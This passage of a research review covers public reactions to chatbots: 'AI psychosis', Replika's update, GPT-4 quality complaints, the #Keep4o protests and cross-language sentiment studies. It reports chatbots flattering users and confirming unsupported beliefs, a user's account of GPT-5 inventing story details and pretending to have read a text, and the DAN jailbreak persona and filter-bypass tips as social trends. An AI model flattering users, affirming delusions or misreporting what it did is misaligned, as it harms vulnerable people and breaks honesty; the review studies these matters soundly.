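Much of the public concern is about "AI psychosis", a popular name for cases in which long conversations with a chatbot leave someone convinced of outlandish things, not necessarily about the chatbot's consciousness. The Human Line Project, which collects such cases, has documented almost 300, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026). TechRadar's *Do you have ‘AI psychosis’?* reports that mental health experts question the term. TechRepublic describes a June 2026 review that proposes a mechanism in which the chatbot mirrors the user's language, gives increasingly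 personal replies and confirms unsupported beliefs. The review presents this as a hypothesis that still needs clinical testing.

Believing that a chatbot is conscious is not in itself a delusion. Peters uses that word only for beliefs that people hold despite overwhelming counterevidence and that damage their lives, for instance by ending a marriage. Lopez likewise found that most of the accounts she examined did not involve psychosis.

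Some users may benefit from believing that a chatbot is conscious. Peters cites a study in which people who rated Replika as more conscious and humanlike also saw it more positively, and reported better moods, self-esteem and relationships. The belief may have made Replika more comforting, but people who already enjoyed talking to it may also have been more likely to call it conscious.

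## Protests when a chatbot changes

Companies can change a chatbot overnight by replacing the model, tightening its filters or adjusting its tone, and users have several times gone to social media to demand the old version back. The best-known protests concerned Replika, a companion app, in February 2023; GPT-4 later that year, when many people thought it had become worse; and GPT-4o in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5.

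### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

Replika lets users create and name a chatbot companion. Subscribers can make it a friend, partner or spouse, and roughly half of users have a romantic relationship with it, according to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024). Until February 2023, subscribers could also engage in erotic role-play. On 3 February, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Replika's parent company, Luka, strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play worldwide without telling users. Companions that used to take part now answered "let's change the subject". Users wrote of heartbreak and rejection, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

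De Freitas and colleagues downloaded 12,793 posts from January and February 2023, from all subreddits with "replika" in their names, and used software to label their tone. Negative posts rose from 23 to 141 a day after the change, and positive ones from 24 to 60. Much of this came from people posting more, as total posts rose from 93 to 374 a day, but the negative share also rose, from about 25% to 38%. That share hardly changed in the same weeks of 2022, or after another Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor updates in general explain the rise.

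Even posts that the software labelled as joyful became more common. Many of these were jokes, irony, tips for getting around the filter, or fond memories of the old companion. Two authors also read 100 posts labelled as sad. Sixty-five expressed sadness, and 40 linked it to the complete loss of the companion.

Posts with phrases such as "I feel alone" increased from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total. The researchers take this as a sign of worse mental health. The distress in these posts is probably real, but the study did not follow the same people over time, and some people may have posted only because they were upset.

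The word "refund" appeared in 3 posts before the change and 321 after it, which suggests that many people also reacted as customers. The title of Kenneth Hanson and Hannah Bolthouse's 2024 study of the Reddit debate compares the removal of erotic role-play to Grand Theft Auto, a violent video game, losing its guns or cars. On this view, the company had taken away what people paid for. De Freitas and colleagues cite the same study for a different complaint. Users said that their Replikas' personalities had changed, which could affect people who had never paid for erotic role-play.

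### Whether it is still the same companion

*When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) summarises the finding that some users concluded the companion was no longer the same entity, even though the app and the accounts still worked. De Freitas and colleagues call this identity discontinuity. They draw on earlier research, inspired by the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which people judged whether someone was still the same person more by morality and personality than by memories. A Replika that remembered everything but rejected its user could therefore seem like someone else.

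To test whether such a change causes grief, the researchers ran two experiments, with 320 and 302 users of companion apps. They asked participants to imagine an update and rate how much they would mourn on a 100-point scale.

| Imagined update | Mourning |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| No change | 8.5 |
| No change, with an option to go back | 16.2 |
| The companion becomes cold | 50.6 |
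| The companion becomes cold, with an option to go back | 39.0 |
| **Second experiment** | |
| No change | 13.9 |
| The companion understands language better | 21.4 |
| The companion can also love over 600 other users at once | 40.0 |

An option to go back reduced mourning for a cold companion but did not remove it. The option increased mourning when nothing had changed, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference. In the second experiment, even a clear improvement led to slightly more mourning than no change.

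These answers are about imagined events, and people may overestimate how much they would grieve. The researchers also surveyed 120 Replika users, who expected to mourn their companion more than a favourite car or brand but less than a pet. They recruited these users from Replika's official forums, where the most devoted customers are likely to be.

On 24 March 2023, Luka let people who had joined before February return to the old version. The experiments suggest that this helped, but *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of companion communities, found that users who believed a change could be undone became trapped in repeated attempts to fix the companion, while those who ended the relationship themselves felt more closure.

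### Complaints that GPT-4 had become worse

Most complaints about GPT-4 were about the quality of its work. In mid-2023, users said it reasoned less well and wrote worse code than it had in March. Late that year they also called it "lazy", because it would write part of a program and leave the rest to them. Dai and colleagues found that complaints about a recent drop in quality reached an early peak of 3.9% of posts on r/ChatGPT in November 2023. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, the Delft study of Reddit, found that negative posts rose steadily and positive ones fell over the 14 months between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

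In July 2023 Peter Welinder, a vice president at OpenAI, denied that the company had made GPT-4 dumber and suggested that people who used it more heavily were noticing faults they had missed before. In December the company acknowledged complaints that GPT-4 had become lazy. It said it had not updated the model since 11 November, that any change was unintentional, and that it was looking into the problem.

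*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, seemed to prove the users right. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In one test, the researchers asked whether numbers such as 19997 were prime and told the model to think step by step before answering yes or no. Accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%.

But all the numbers in that first test were prime, so a model would have scored 100% by always answering "yes" and 0% by always answering "no". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tried numbers that were not prime and concluded that GPT-4 had changed its usual guess rather than lost a skill. Chen, Zaharia and Zou then added such numbers to their own test. Accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%, which is about as accurate as tossing a coin. They attributed this partly to the June version's tendency to skip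 the steps it had been told to write out.

The March version's steps were not always sound either. In one answer printed in the paper, it correctly identified 19997 as prime but tested only the primes up to 41. The same answer gave the required limit as about 141 and included a false claim that all the necessary primes had been checked.

A similar objection applies to the programming test, which counted a program as successful only if it ran exactly as the model returned it. The success rate fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. These marks make code easier to read in a chat window but stop it from running. With the marks removed, the June programs did at least as well as the March ones.

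The test therefore measured a change in formatting more than a loss of ability. Still, a company whose software ran GPT-4's code automatically would have found in June that the software no longer worked, and would have had good reason to complain.

### Telling a real decline from fading novelty

Welinder's explanation is plausible, because people can see more failures even if the failure rate stays the same. Suppose GPT-4 always gets 5% of questions wrong. Someone who asks two questions a day will see about three wrong answers a month. If they come to rely on it and ask twenty a day, they will see about thirty. People also tend to try harder tasks once the easy ones have worked.

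Asking a chatbot an old question again is a poor test of whether it has changed, because its answers vary from one attempt to the next and people tend to save the best ones. If someone saved an unusually good poem in March and asks for it again in June, the new one will probably be worse even if the model is identical. A sound comparison needs access to the old version, many questions chosen in advance, several attempts at each, and judges who do not know which version wrote which answer.

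Posts could provide some evidence of whether a chatbot had changed or its novelty had worn off, if researchers knew when each writer had started using it. After a real change, new and long-standing users should begin to complain at about the same time. If the novelty is wearing off, people should complain after a similar length of use, whatever the date. This would be hard to test in r/ChatGPT because most people posted there only once.

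Users are sometimes right that a chatbot has become worse. Anthropic acknowledged a bug in Claude 4.1 that lasted from 28 to 31 August 2025, and the share of posts that perceived a decline in performance rose by 6.8 points after that model's release. But the number of complaints alone is not enough to tell which were justified, and some users expected a decline before they could have seen one. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* describes a post from around the release that advised people to save their results as proof for when the company quietly made the model worse. Another user insisted that the problem had continued after Anthropic declared it fixed.

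### The reaction to GPT-5

In April 2025, users complained that GPT-4o flattered them too much. Within days, OpenAI withdrew the update that had caused the flattery and said it had focused too much on short-term feedback from users.

On 7 August, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model and removed GPT-4o for most users. Users complained that GPT-5 was too cold. OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch presentation. According to *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), one student told Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying users.

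Dai and colleagues counted 4,898 posts in r/ChatGPT in the week after the release, or about 700 a day, compared with an average of 125 over three years. They identified 1,332 of these (27%) as complaints because they had at least one of three features:

- frustration with or hatred of a version of the product (598 posts)
- dissatisfaction with the removal of GPT-4o and the loss of control (552)
- lost, deleted or missing conversations (370)

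They then looked for emotional involvement in the complaints. Their existing labels for therapy and attachment applied to 164. They examined the subjects within two of the features more closely and found 242 more, for a total of 406, or 30.5%. Of the added posts, 73 expressed grief or emotional loss over missing conversations. The other 169 either told emotional stories about companion-like relationships or criticised emotional limits on the models.

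Dai and colleagues describe 30.5% as a minimum, and they may well have missed some posts, since they found no emotional subtype within the largest feature. But their definition is broad, because a person can object to emotional limits on a chatbot without being attached to one. Counting only the narrower labels gives 12%, so by either figure most complaints showed no sign of attachment.

*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* compared posts from the 46 days before GPT-5's release with posts from the 46 days after it. Negative posts about OpenAI's models rose by 10.3 points and positive ones fell by 3.5, the worst shift in the balance between the two for any OpenAI model since GPT-4. Complaints about declining performance (up 9.3 points) and about a model that did not live up to its publicity (up 8.8) grew most. Frustration about removed features rose by 6.8 points. One writer reported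 that GPT-5 had invented details of a story and pretended to have read it, while GPT-4o used to notice irony and symbolism without being asked.

The share of posts that described ChatGPT as a personal companion fell by 4.1 points. Attachment may still have been important, because a post by someone mourning GPT-4o might have been counted under removed features instead. The study also checked posts for only some of the concepts, which could have affected the result.

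After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, negative posts fell by 4.3 points and positive ones rose by 3.1. The Delft researchers call this a partial recovery, due more to fading anger than to enthusiasm. Posts about censorship and the model's limits fell by 10.6 points, and posts about removed features fell by 9.2. Other complaints increased, including some about technical faults and moderation.

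GPT-5.1 may not account for all of the improvement. The period before its release began in late September, just as an OpenAI executive confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of an emotional conversation, whatever model the user had chosen. That news caused a new round of protest, so the comparison started at an unusually bad time.

### A third of complaints and 2% of messages

Almost a third of the complaints about GPT-5 involved emotions, but by OpenAI's count only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages did. Both figures can be correct because they measure different things.

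The share of complaints that come from attached users depends on how many such users there are and how likely they are to complain:

share of complaints = *a* × *p* / (*a* × *p* + (1 − *a*) × *q*)

Here *a* is the share of users who are attached to the chatbot, *p* is the chance that an attached user posts a complaint, and *q* is the chance that any other user does. If 2% of users are attached, they would have to be about 22 times as likely as others to complain to write 30.5% of the complaints. That is quite possible, since someone who has lost a companion has far more reason to post than someone who uses the chatbot for spreadsheet formulas.

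The share of attached users could also be much higher than 2%. For example, 2% of all messages would be emotional if one user in ten were attached and a fifth of these users' messages were about feelings or companionship, assuming that everyone sends the same number of messages and nobody else discusses these subjects. Attached users would then need to be only about four times as likely to complain. People can also become fond of a chatbot they use for work, and a count of messages by subject would miss this if they never discussed their feelings.

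Dai and colleagues see the gap between the two figures as some evidence of how strongly ChatGPT affected people. The gap suggests that the attached users felt strongly, but it gives little indication of how many there were, and neither figure measures how many people were harmed.

### What the #Keep4o protesters wanted

Protesters on X, formerly Twitter, used the hashtag #Keep4o. Lai collected 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025, and two researchers read them all. About 13% expressed practical dependence on GPT-4o, such as having built a creative business around it, and 27% expressed attachment. One user, who had a companion called Rui, wrote of the new model, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui".

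Practical dependence and attachment, which Lai treats as separate grounds for protest, often occurred together. Of the 192 posts that expressed practical dependence, 93 also expressed attachment, compared with about 52 expected if the two were unrelated.

Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues found a similar connection in their 2025 study of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a subreddit for people with AI partners. In the 1,506 popular posts they examined, more people said the relationship had developed while they were using a chatbot for something else (10.2%) than said they had sought one (6.5%). About 17% of the posts were about coping with model updates, one of the six main subjects.

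Many #Keep4o posts also complained about the loss of choice. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to", one user wrote. Lai argues that this loss turned private grievances into a collective protest about rights. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (27.7% compared with 14.9%).

That result depends on very few posts. Of the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", about 16 (52%) used the language of rights. Among the 41 with milder but still explicit wording, the share was 14.6%, no higher than in the rest. The 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts, so a handful of people could have produced the pattern. Lai calls the evidence for a threshold suggestive and notes that it shows an association, not a cause.

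Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the protest until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model that people were trying to save, sorted the posts. About 40% of those that were clear enough to sort gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and each could count towards up to two of these categories:

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
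|---|---|
| Trust and the continuity of a relationship | 36.7% |
| The style and quality of its replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25.2% |
| Personalised help and a history of working together | 11.4% |

Arguments about rights were thus common over the longer period, though a campaign's arguments may develop. Only 2.3% of the posts that could be sorted were mainly about alternatives, such as moving to another service. Lai suggests that people saw their companion as inseparable from OpenAI's model, so moving it elsewhere made no sense to them. By contrast, when the companion app Soulmate closed, some users tried to recreate their companions on other services. But the #Keep4o hashtag could explain much of the low figure, because people who had happily switched to another chatbot had little reason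 to post under it.

### How GPT-4o was retired

OpenAI's statements contributed to the dispute. It said that GPT-5 improved on earlier models partly by reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance", which some users could read as a judgement on them. In November 2025, a member of its technical staff known online as Roon wrote that GPT-4o was "an insufficiently aligned model" and that he hoped it would die soon, then deleted the post. OpenAI also acknowledged that some people had needed more time to adapt and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

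On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o, and it removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. Wu found that #Keep4o posts peaked around that date, at a higher level than in August 2025. This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

People can agree that users were attached to GPT-4o but disagree about what OpenAI should have done. Lai argues that a company that encourages companionship takes on a duty to end it carefully, for example by offering archives or continued access to old models. But one researcher cited in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) regards the attachment itself as a safety concern, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. If that is right, keeping the model available could make some users more dependent on it, though removing it suddenly could still hurt them.

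*Empathy Is Not What Changed* tested whether GPT-5 was colder than GPT-4o, as protesters said, and concluded that the model's empathy had not changed. Such tests are now harder to run on the versions of GPT-4o that people were defending, because on 17 February 2026 OpenAI also withdrew the version that developers could use to follow ChatGPT's updates to the model. According to Wu, the latest fixed version still available to developers dates from November 2024, before the flattering update and the protests.

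## Discussion in Chinese, Japanese and other languages

About two thirds of the tweets about ChatGPT in its first months were in English, and most studies cover only English. Comparing languages is difficult because software that classifies tone works better in some than in others. In China, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT, researchers also have to rely on data from platforms that delete posts.

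### Comparing mood across languages

Leiter and colleagues' hashtag dataset contained tweets in 61 languages. Their sentiment classifier scored 71% on a common measure of accuracy in English but only 53% in Hindi, so they machine-translated every tweet into English first. English tweets were the most positive. Over the ten weeks, sentiment fell in English, French and German, while in Japanese and Spanish it started low and rose. The sentiment gap between English and the other languages was small and narrowing.

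The researchers attribute these differences to what the tweets were about. Tweets about business were the least negative, and those about news and social concerns were the most negative. A large share of the English tweets were about business and technology. Among Japanese tweets, those subjects became more common and news became less common, which could have raised the average sentiment even if nobody's opinion of ChatGPT improved.

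Translation may also have contributed. If it loses the tone of slang and jokes, some enthusiastic or angry tweets will look neutral. Positive tweets outnumbered negative ones, so this would lower the average sentiment for every language except English.

Murayama, Miyazaki and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception*, collected 6,864,568 tweets in 14 languages about ChatGPT, image generators and other AI tools. They measured sentiment with a separate classifier for each language instead of translating the tweets. A tweet's score was the probability that it was positive minus the probability that it was negative, so it ranged from −1 to 1.

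Sentiment scores from different classifiers are not directly comparable. Dutch tweets about chatbots averaged 0.117 and French ones 0.130, but random samples of 50,000 tweets per language from 2022 averaged 0.531 in Dutch and 0.051 in French. Dutch users may be much more positive on Twitter, or the Dutch classifier may give higher scores. Either way, tweets about chatbots were far less positive than usual in Dutch and slightly more positive than usual in French.

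| Language | Tweets about chatbots | Everyday tweets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.130 | 0.051 | +0.079 |
| English | 0.175 | 0.116 | +0.059 |
| Turkish | 0.166 | 0.222 | −0.056 |
| Spanish | −0.349 | −0.277 | −0.072 |
| Korean | 0.199 | 0.279 | −0.080 |
| German | −0.118 | −0.029 | −0.089 |
| Chinese | −0.095 | 0.026 | −0.121 |
| Portuguese | −0.297 | −0.174 | −0.123 |
| Arabic | 0.127 | 0.286 | −0.159 |
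| Japanese | 0.064 | 0.263 | −0.199 |
| Dutch | 0.117 | 0.531 | −0.414 |
| Russian | −0.040 | 0.379 | −0.419 |
| Indonesian | −0.374 | 0.123 | −0.497 |
| Italian | −0.599 | −0.047 | −0.552 |

Image generators scored better, and were above the everyday level in every language except Japanese, Chinese and Russian. Murayama and colleagues suggest that these tools mainly attracted enthusiasts, while ChatGPT also reached people who worried about their jobs.

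The baseline corrects for a classifier that scores tweets too high or too low overall, but not for one that gives more extreme scores. The table therefore can't show that Italians disliked chatbots seven times as much as Koreans did. Many tweets about AI are also news, which a classifier might score lower than the birthday greetings and jokes in everyday tweets, whatever the writer thinks of AI. Tweets about another technology, such as smartphones, would make a better baseline.

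### Italy's ban

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy for about a month. Murayama and colleagues found that words related to Italy became characteristic of tweets about AI in every language they studied except Japanese and Korean. Italians wrote about European data protection law and about VPNs, which get around such blocks by hiding a user's location.

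The researchers also found that sentiment dropped in several languages on 29 March and connect this with the ban, but the authority didn't issue its order until 30 March and announced it the next day. The open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments was already in the news on 29 March and is a more likely cause of the initial drop. The ban also doesn't explain the very low Italian score in the table, since Italian sentiment towards chatbots had been around −0.5 since ChatGPT's launch.

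### National culture

Rauchfleisch and colleagues tried to explain such differences by culture. They identified users' countries from Twitter profiles and looked up each country's scores on three scales by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, which run from about 0 to 100. The scales measure individualism (putting oneself before one's group), uncertainty avoidance (discomfort with ambiguity), and power distance (acceptance of unequal power). About 705,000 users in the dataset were from countries with scores.

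Users from more individualistic countries started tweeting about ChatGPT earlier and were more critical of it. A 50-point difference in individualism was associated with about 35% higher odds that a tweet was unfavourable rather than neutral, and 14% lower odds that it was favourable. The same difference in uncertainty avoidance was associated with about 10% lower odds of a favourable tweet, but had no clear relation to unfavourable tweets or to when users started tweeting. Power distance had no clear relation to any of the measured outcomes.

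This method treats each country as a single culture. Every user in India gets the same score, whatever their language, religion, class or education, and the Indians who tweeted about ChatGPT in December 2022 were hardly typical of the country. Rauchfleisch and colleagues reply that Hofstede defined culture as a property of groups and that researchers should measure it only at that level. But then the results are about countries and may not hold for individuals.

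The distinction matters because earlier surveys in the United States found that individualistic people liked AI more. Both findings could be right. For example, Sweden could be more individualistic than Brazil and more critical of ChatGPT, even if the more individualistic people within each country liked ChatGPT more.

Countries with high individualism scores also tend to be richer, and the model controls for neither wealth nor knowledge of English. Users in Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria may have joined later because the early news was mostly in English. Japan started early despite its reputation as a collectivist country. The researchers suggest that globalisation has made it more individualistic, but adjusting the explanation after the fact like this makes it hard to test.

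### Early and late users in Japan

Fukuma, Noda and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Quantitative-Qualitative Topical Preference*, collected 811,050 Japanese tweets about ChatGPT, including retweets, up to 20 February 2023. The number of people tweeting about it for the first time fell during December and rose again in mid-January. The researchers divided users into early and late groups at the low point, 31 December.

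The study compared the two groups' tweets from that date on, so that both were reacting to much the same events. In those weeks, the early users wrote about 1.5 tweets each, excluding retweets, and the late users about 0.8.

Early users were more interested in future developments, such as GPT-4, the idea of connecting ChatGPT to the calculation engine Wolfram Alpha, and a rival chatbot from DeepMind. Late users wrote more about practical matters, such as a spreadsheet that drafted reports for care workers and whether ChatGPT could replace search engines. They also expressed a wider range of views within the same topic.

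Some of the late topics were advertisements for essay-writing services and cryptocurrency news, so promotional posts account for part of the difference. The researchers used ChatGPT to help summarise the topics, and one of the printed summaries is only a statement that the text is in Japanese and cannot be summarised.

The most common Japanese topic in the study by Murayama and colleagues consisted of tweets that added "-kun" or "-chan" to the names of AI tools, as in "ChatGPT-kun". Japanese speakers use these familiar endings for children, friends, junior colleagues, pets and mascots. Their use for AI tools is probably mostly playful, like much of the figurative talk about chatbots in English.

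### Talking about a product that is not on sale

China blocks ChatGPT's web address, but not every foreign chatbot's. *Measuring DNS Censorship of Generative AI Platforms* (2024) found that Claude and Google's Gemini were not on the blocklist it tested. Many people get around the block. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) compared Asian countries whose scientists would benefit similarly from ChatGPT's help with English, and found that scientists without legal access used it no less than those with access.

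China also blocks Twitter, so tweets in Chinese come from people abroad, in Taiwan or Hong Kong, or using a VPN. Relative to their total number of tweets, these users discussed AI tools 1.67 times as much as English speakers did, the highest rate in the 14-language study. Several of the words most characteristic of their tweets are in the traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The prompts in their screenshots were often political. One of the most common topics, with the keywords "xi", "jinping" and "dictator", would probably be censored on a mainland platform.

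Most studies of mainland Chinese opinion use Weibo, a platform similar to Twitter with about 600 million monthly users. Chen, Chen and Lu (2025), in *Buzz Across Borders*, collected a year of Weibo posts containing "ChatGPT". They separated 30,061 posts by media accounts from 226,374 by everyone else, and compared both with English-language news and Facebook. Weibo users paid little attention to ChatGPT until late January 2023, almost two months after its launch. Interest peaked in February and had fallen to a low level about four months later, while on Facebook it stayed high.

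According to What's on Weibo, a website about Chinese social media, users shared poems that ChatGPT had written about Chinese cities and asked it for breakfast ideas. In *The Absence of ChatGPT's Presence*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues compared technology communities with ordinary Weibo users and found that overcoming restrictions on access was a prominent topic, which they say research on online discussion of language models had missed. Murayama and colleagues found a similar topic in Arabic, with many tweets offering ChatGPT accounts or help activating one, often through WhatsApp.

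### Whether Weibo was hostile

For *Last Week with ChatGPT*, Tian, Tong and colleagues (2023) collected 145,219 Weibo posts that combined the hashtag #ChatGPT with one of 16 other terms, such as "education" or "cheating". The total is the sum of the counts for each term, so a post containing two of them was probably counted twice. They used a multilingual classifier and compared posts from before and after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023.

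Before GPT-4, 82.7% of the posts about education were neutral, 15% negative and 2.3% positive. Afterwards, the positive share rose to 4.4% and the negative share fell to 12.2%. Among posts about exams and cheating, the negative share fell from 41.9% to 23.7%. Tian and colleagues suggest that people had become more familiar with ChatGPT and that schools had started using detection tools.

But the mix of posts also changed. This category combines two search terms, "examination" and "cheating". Posts found with "cheating" fell from 1,569 to 138, or from 45% of the category to 9%. If 70% of the cheating posts and 19% of the exam posts were negative in both periods, the overall figures would be

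0.45 × 70% + 0.55 × 19% ≈ 42%

0.09 × 70% + 0.91 × 19% ≈ 24%

These match the reported figures almost exactly, although in the example neither group of posts became less negative. Perhaps people stopped talking about cheating after the school term started. The users also changed, since only 5,780 of the 24,647 people who posted after GPT-4's release had posted before it.

The large neutral share is also hard to interpret. Tian and colleagues did not separate media accounts from the public, so some of the neutral posts may be news headlines about ChatGPT, which don't show what readers think.

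Other studies found more positive attitudes. *Benchmarking ChatGPT and DeepSeek in April 2025* (2025) cites an analysis of 67,000 Weibo posts in which most opinions of ChatGPT were favourable, despite some doubts about education and jobs. *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* (2024) compared about a million Chinese and American posts about conversational agents in general, including voice assistants and robots. Chinese users mostly expressed positive emotions and treated the agents as a source of pleasure, while Americans saw them more as tools and had mixed feelings. People may well enjoy a talking robot and still worry about ChatGPT in exams, so these results don't necessarily conflict.

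### Ernie Bot and national competition

The Chinese search company Baidu announced its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in February 2023 and presented it on 16 March. Chen and colleagues looked at the most reposted news about it. A post of 7 February about Baidu's tests, which also mentioned a rise of nearly 6% in the company's share price, got 6,602 reposts. The researchers see strong national pride in this coverage, but the posts they describe could equally be read as business news. The excitement also came before the public could try the chatbot.

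Chinese media wrote more about companies and less about education than English-language news did. About 18.5% of their posts on ChatGPT were about China's technology industry, compared with 14.9% of English-language news articles, and 10.9% were about education, compared with 16.2%. Chen and colleagues think people had less reason to discuss ChatGPT's effects on schools when most pupils couldn't officially use it.

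*The AI revolution and techno-nationalism* (2024) relates the discussion to the trade war and American restrictions on Chinese technology companies. Dong, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT, A New Battlefield of Techno-Nationalism in China*, found that people who saw ChatGPT as a contest between nations showed more emotion about it, beyond any interest in what it could do.

*Unraveling Public Conspiracy Theories Toward ChatGPT in China* (2024) examined 1,576 Weibo posts and found deep distrust of foreign technology, as well as claims that governments were manipulating the birth rate. The study argues that such theories spread because people could not use ChatGPT themselves. It selected posts for their relevance to conspiracy theories, so it doesn't show how common the theories were.

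Ernie Bot attracted much less discussion than ChatGPT. Tian and colleagues calculate that there were about 16 times as many posts a month about ChatGPT. But they averaged the posts about ChatGPT over its first five months, which include the February peak, and the posts about Ernie Bot over 14 months that include a long quiet period. A comparison over the same weeks would probably give a smaller ratio.

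Some of the discussion of Ernie Bot was critical rather than proud. *Public Perceptions of Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2023) found users who complained that it was openly sexist and blamed the culture it had learned from. Some also criticized Chinese society and the government.

### What Weibo leaves for researchers to collect

The researchers who found those complaints in April 2023 searched again on 22 August. They got only one result, and the posts they had recorded were no longer visible. They attribute this to censorship. Some users may have deleted their own posts, but that is unlikely to explain why nearly all the posts disappeared.

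Deletion can change the apparent balance of opinion. If 100 posts criticise Ernie Bot and 100 praise it, and moderators remove 60 of the critical posts and 10 of the others, a researcher who collects the posts afterwards will find that 31% are critical, although half were originally. Researchers can limit this problem by collecting posts as they appear, but Weibo gives academics little access to its data. Chen and colleagues had to use a program that copied results from Weibo's search page, which can only show posts that the platform still displays.

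People also avoid writing posts that they expect moderators to remove, and even the fastest collection would miss those opinions.

The influence of media accounts depends on how researchers choose their sample. In Chen and colleagues' sample of the two busiest weeks of news about ChatGPT, financial and technology outlets dominated, and no Communist Party newspaper was among the ten most active accounts. These outlets copied one another heavily. Three of the ten most reposted items about Ernie Bot had the same message and video. If a study did not separate the media from the public, such copies would look like widespread agreement.

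*Where Does Rhetorical Distortion Live?* (2026), a study of exaggeration by influencers on several platforms, used a Weibo sample weighted towards official media and institutions. Its software also misclassified ordinary Chinese expressions such as "in history" as exaggeration when they appeared in factual news. The study therefore did not interpret the gap between its Chinese and English results as a difference between the languages.

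### DAN as a boyfriend on Xiaohongshu

Tian and colleagues chose Weibo partly because other platforms were harder to study. Posts on WeChat are visible only to friends, the question-and-answer site Zhihu attracts specialists, and Xiaohongshu, a lifestyle app with mostly female users, consists largely of pictures and video. On the video site Bilibili, people seem to have discussed mainly technical uses such as writing code. Text-based studies were therefore likely to miss one of the most popular Chinese trends involving ChatGPT.

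In spring 2024, young women on Xiaohongshu began posting their flirtations with DAN, an unrestricted ChatGPT character that Reddit users had invented over a year earlier. Sixth Tone's *How DAN, ChatGPT’s Rogue Twin, Is Wooing Young Chinese* reports that the hashtag #DanMode had nearly 15 million views. In videos by the best-known participant, Lisa Li, DAN called her "little kitten" and told her not to get sentimental. Many of her 821,000 followers did not realise at first that the deep voice belonged to a chatbot.

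A woman who worked in technology compared talking to DAN to flirting with a "frat boy", but one designed to please her. Yi Jingjing, who researches dating simulations for women, told Sixth Tone that many Chinese women now prefer light, emotionally supportive relationships to traditional ones with heavy responsibilities. A chatbot also costs little and is less risky than a stranger.

These users were fairly open about having shaped DAN's personality themselves. They traded advice on how to do it, and Li said that anyone who wanted a wholesome DAN had to ask for one. In English-language discussions of jailbreaking, by contrast, a common story is that the prompt frees a character who was there all along. Li also insisted that DAN was not human, and she took OpenAI's restrictions as a reminder of that.

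The 15 million views show that people liked to watch, but they are weak evidence of how many had such a relationship. The trend wasn't confined to China. Li grew up in Beijing but worked at a university in California, where ChatGPT was freely available, and she had discovered DAN on the Western version of TikTok.

### DeepSeek and the move away from "ChatGPT"

Few studies examine how people on Chinese platforms received DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. English-speaking Reddit users complained that it refused to discuss politically sensitive subjects. Similar complaints on Weibo would be politically sensitive too, so finding few of them would not show that Chinese users were content.

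Another difficulty is that a study searching only for "ChatGPT" would miss much of the Chinese discussion of AI and might conclude that Chinese users had lost interest in chatbots. By 2025, Chinese students could choose between foreign chatbots and domestic ones such as DeepSeek, Doubao and Qwen (*Between Regulation and Accessibility*, 2025). People had also begun to discuss AI without naming a particular product. When the national college entrance exam set an essay on AI in June 2024, "AI" was among the hottest words on Weibo that week (Koetse, *China's 2024 Gaokao Triggers Online Discussions on AI*, 2024).

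### Languages that researchers have barely studied

Korean had the lowest rate of discussion in the 14-language study, at 7% of the English rate. That seems implausibly low given Koreans' interest in technology. Murayama and colleagues warn that their mostly English search terms may have missed local names for AI tools. Koreans often write "Chat" in the Korean alphabet.

Rauchfleisch and colleagues cite two studies of Arabic tweets about ChatGPT, but judging by their titles, both are mainly about how well different programs classify sentiment. The large comparisons include Spanish and Portuguese but treat the speakers of each language as a single community, although they live on several continents.

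Murayama and colleagues chose the 14 languages that appeared most often in the tweets they collected, which left out Hindi, Bengali, Urdu, Vietnamese and all African languages. Leiter and colleagues' dataset may include some of these, but they reported separate results only for its five most common languages.

India produced 7.8% of the tweets about ChatGPT that Rauchfleisch and colleagues could assign to a country, more than any other country except the United States. Nigeria and South Africa were among the 30 most active countries. Most of these tweets were probably in English. Researchers therefore know about Indian and Nigerian opinion mainly from people who tweet in English, who may differ in education and occupation from those who would discuss ChatGPT in Hindi, Hausa or Yoruba.

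## How far the measurements can be trusted

A finding such as "19% of tweets about ChatGPT were negative" depends on which posts the researchers could download, who wrote them, which ones the researchers threw out and how well software labelled the rest. Mistakes at any of these steps affect the final number, and collecting more posts does not correct them.

### Getting the posts

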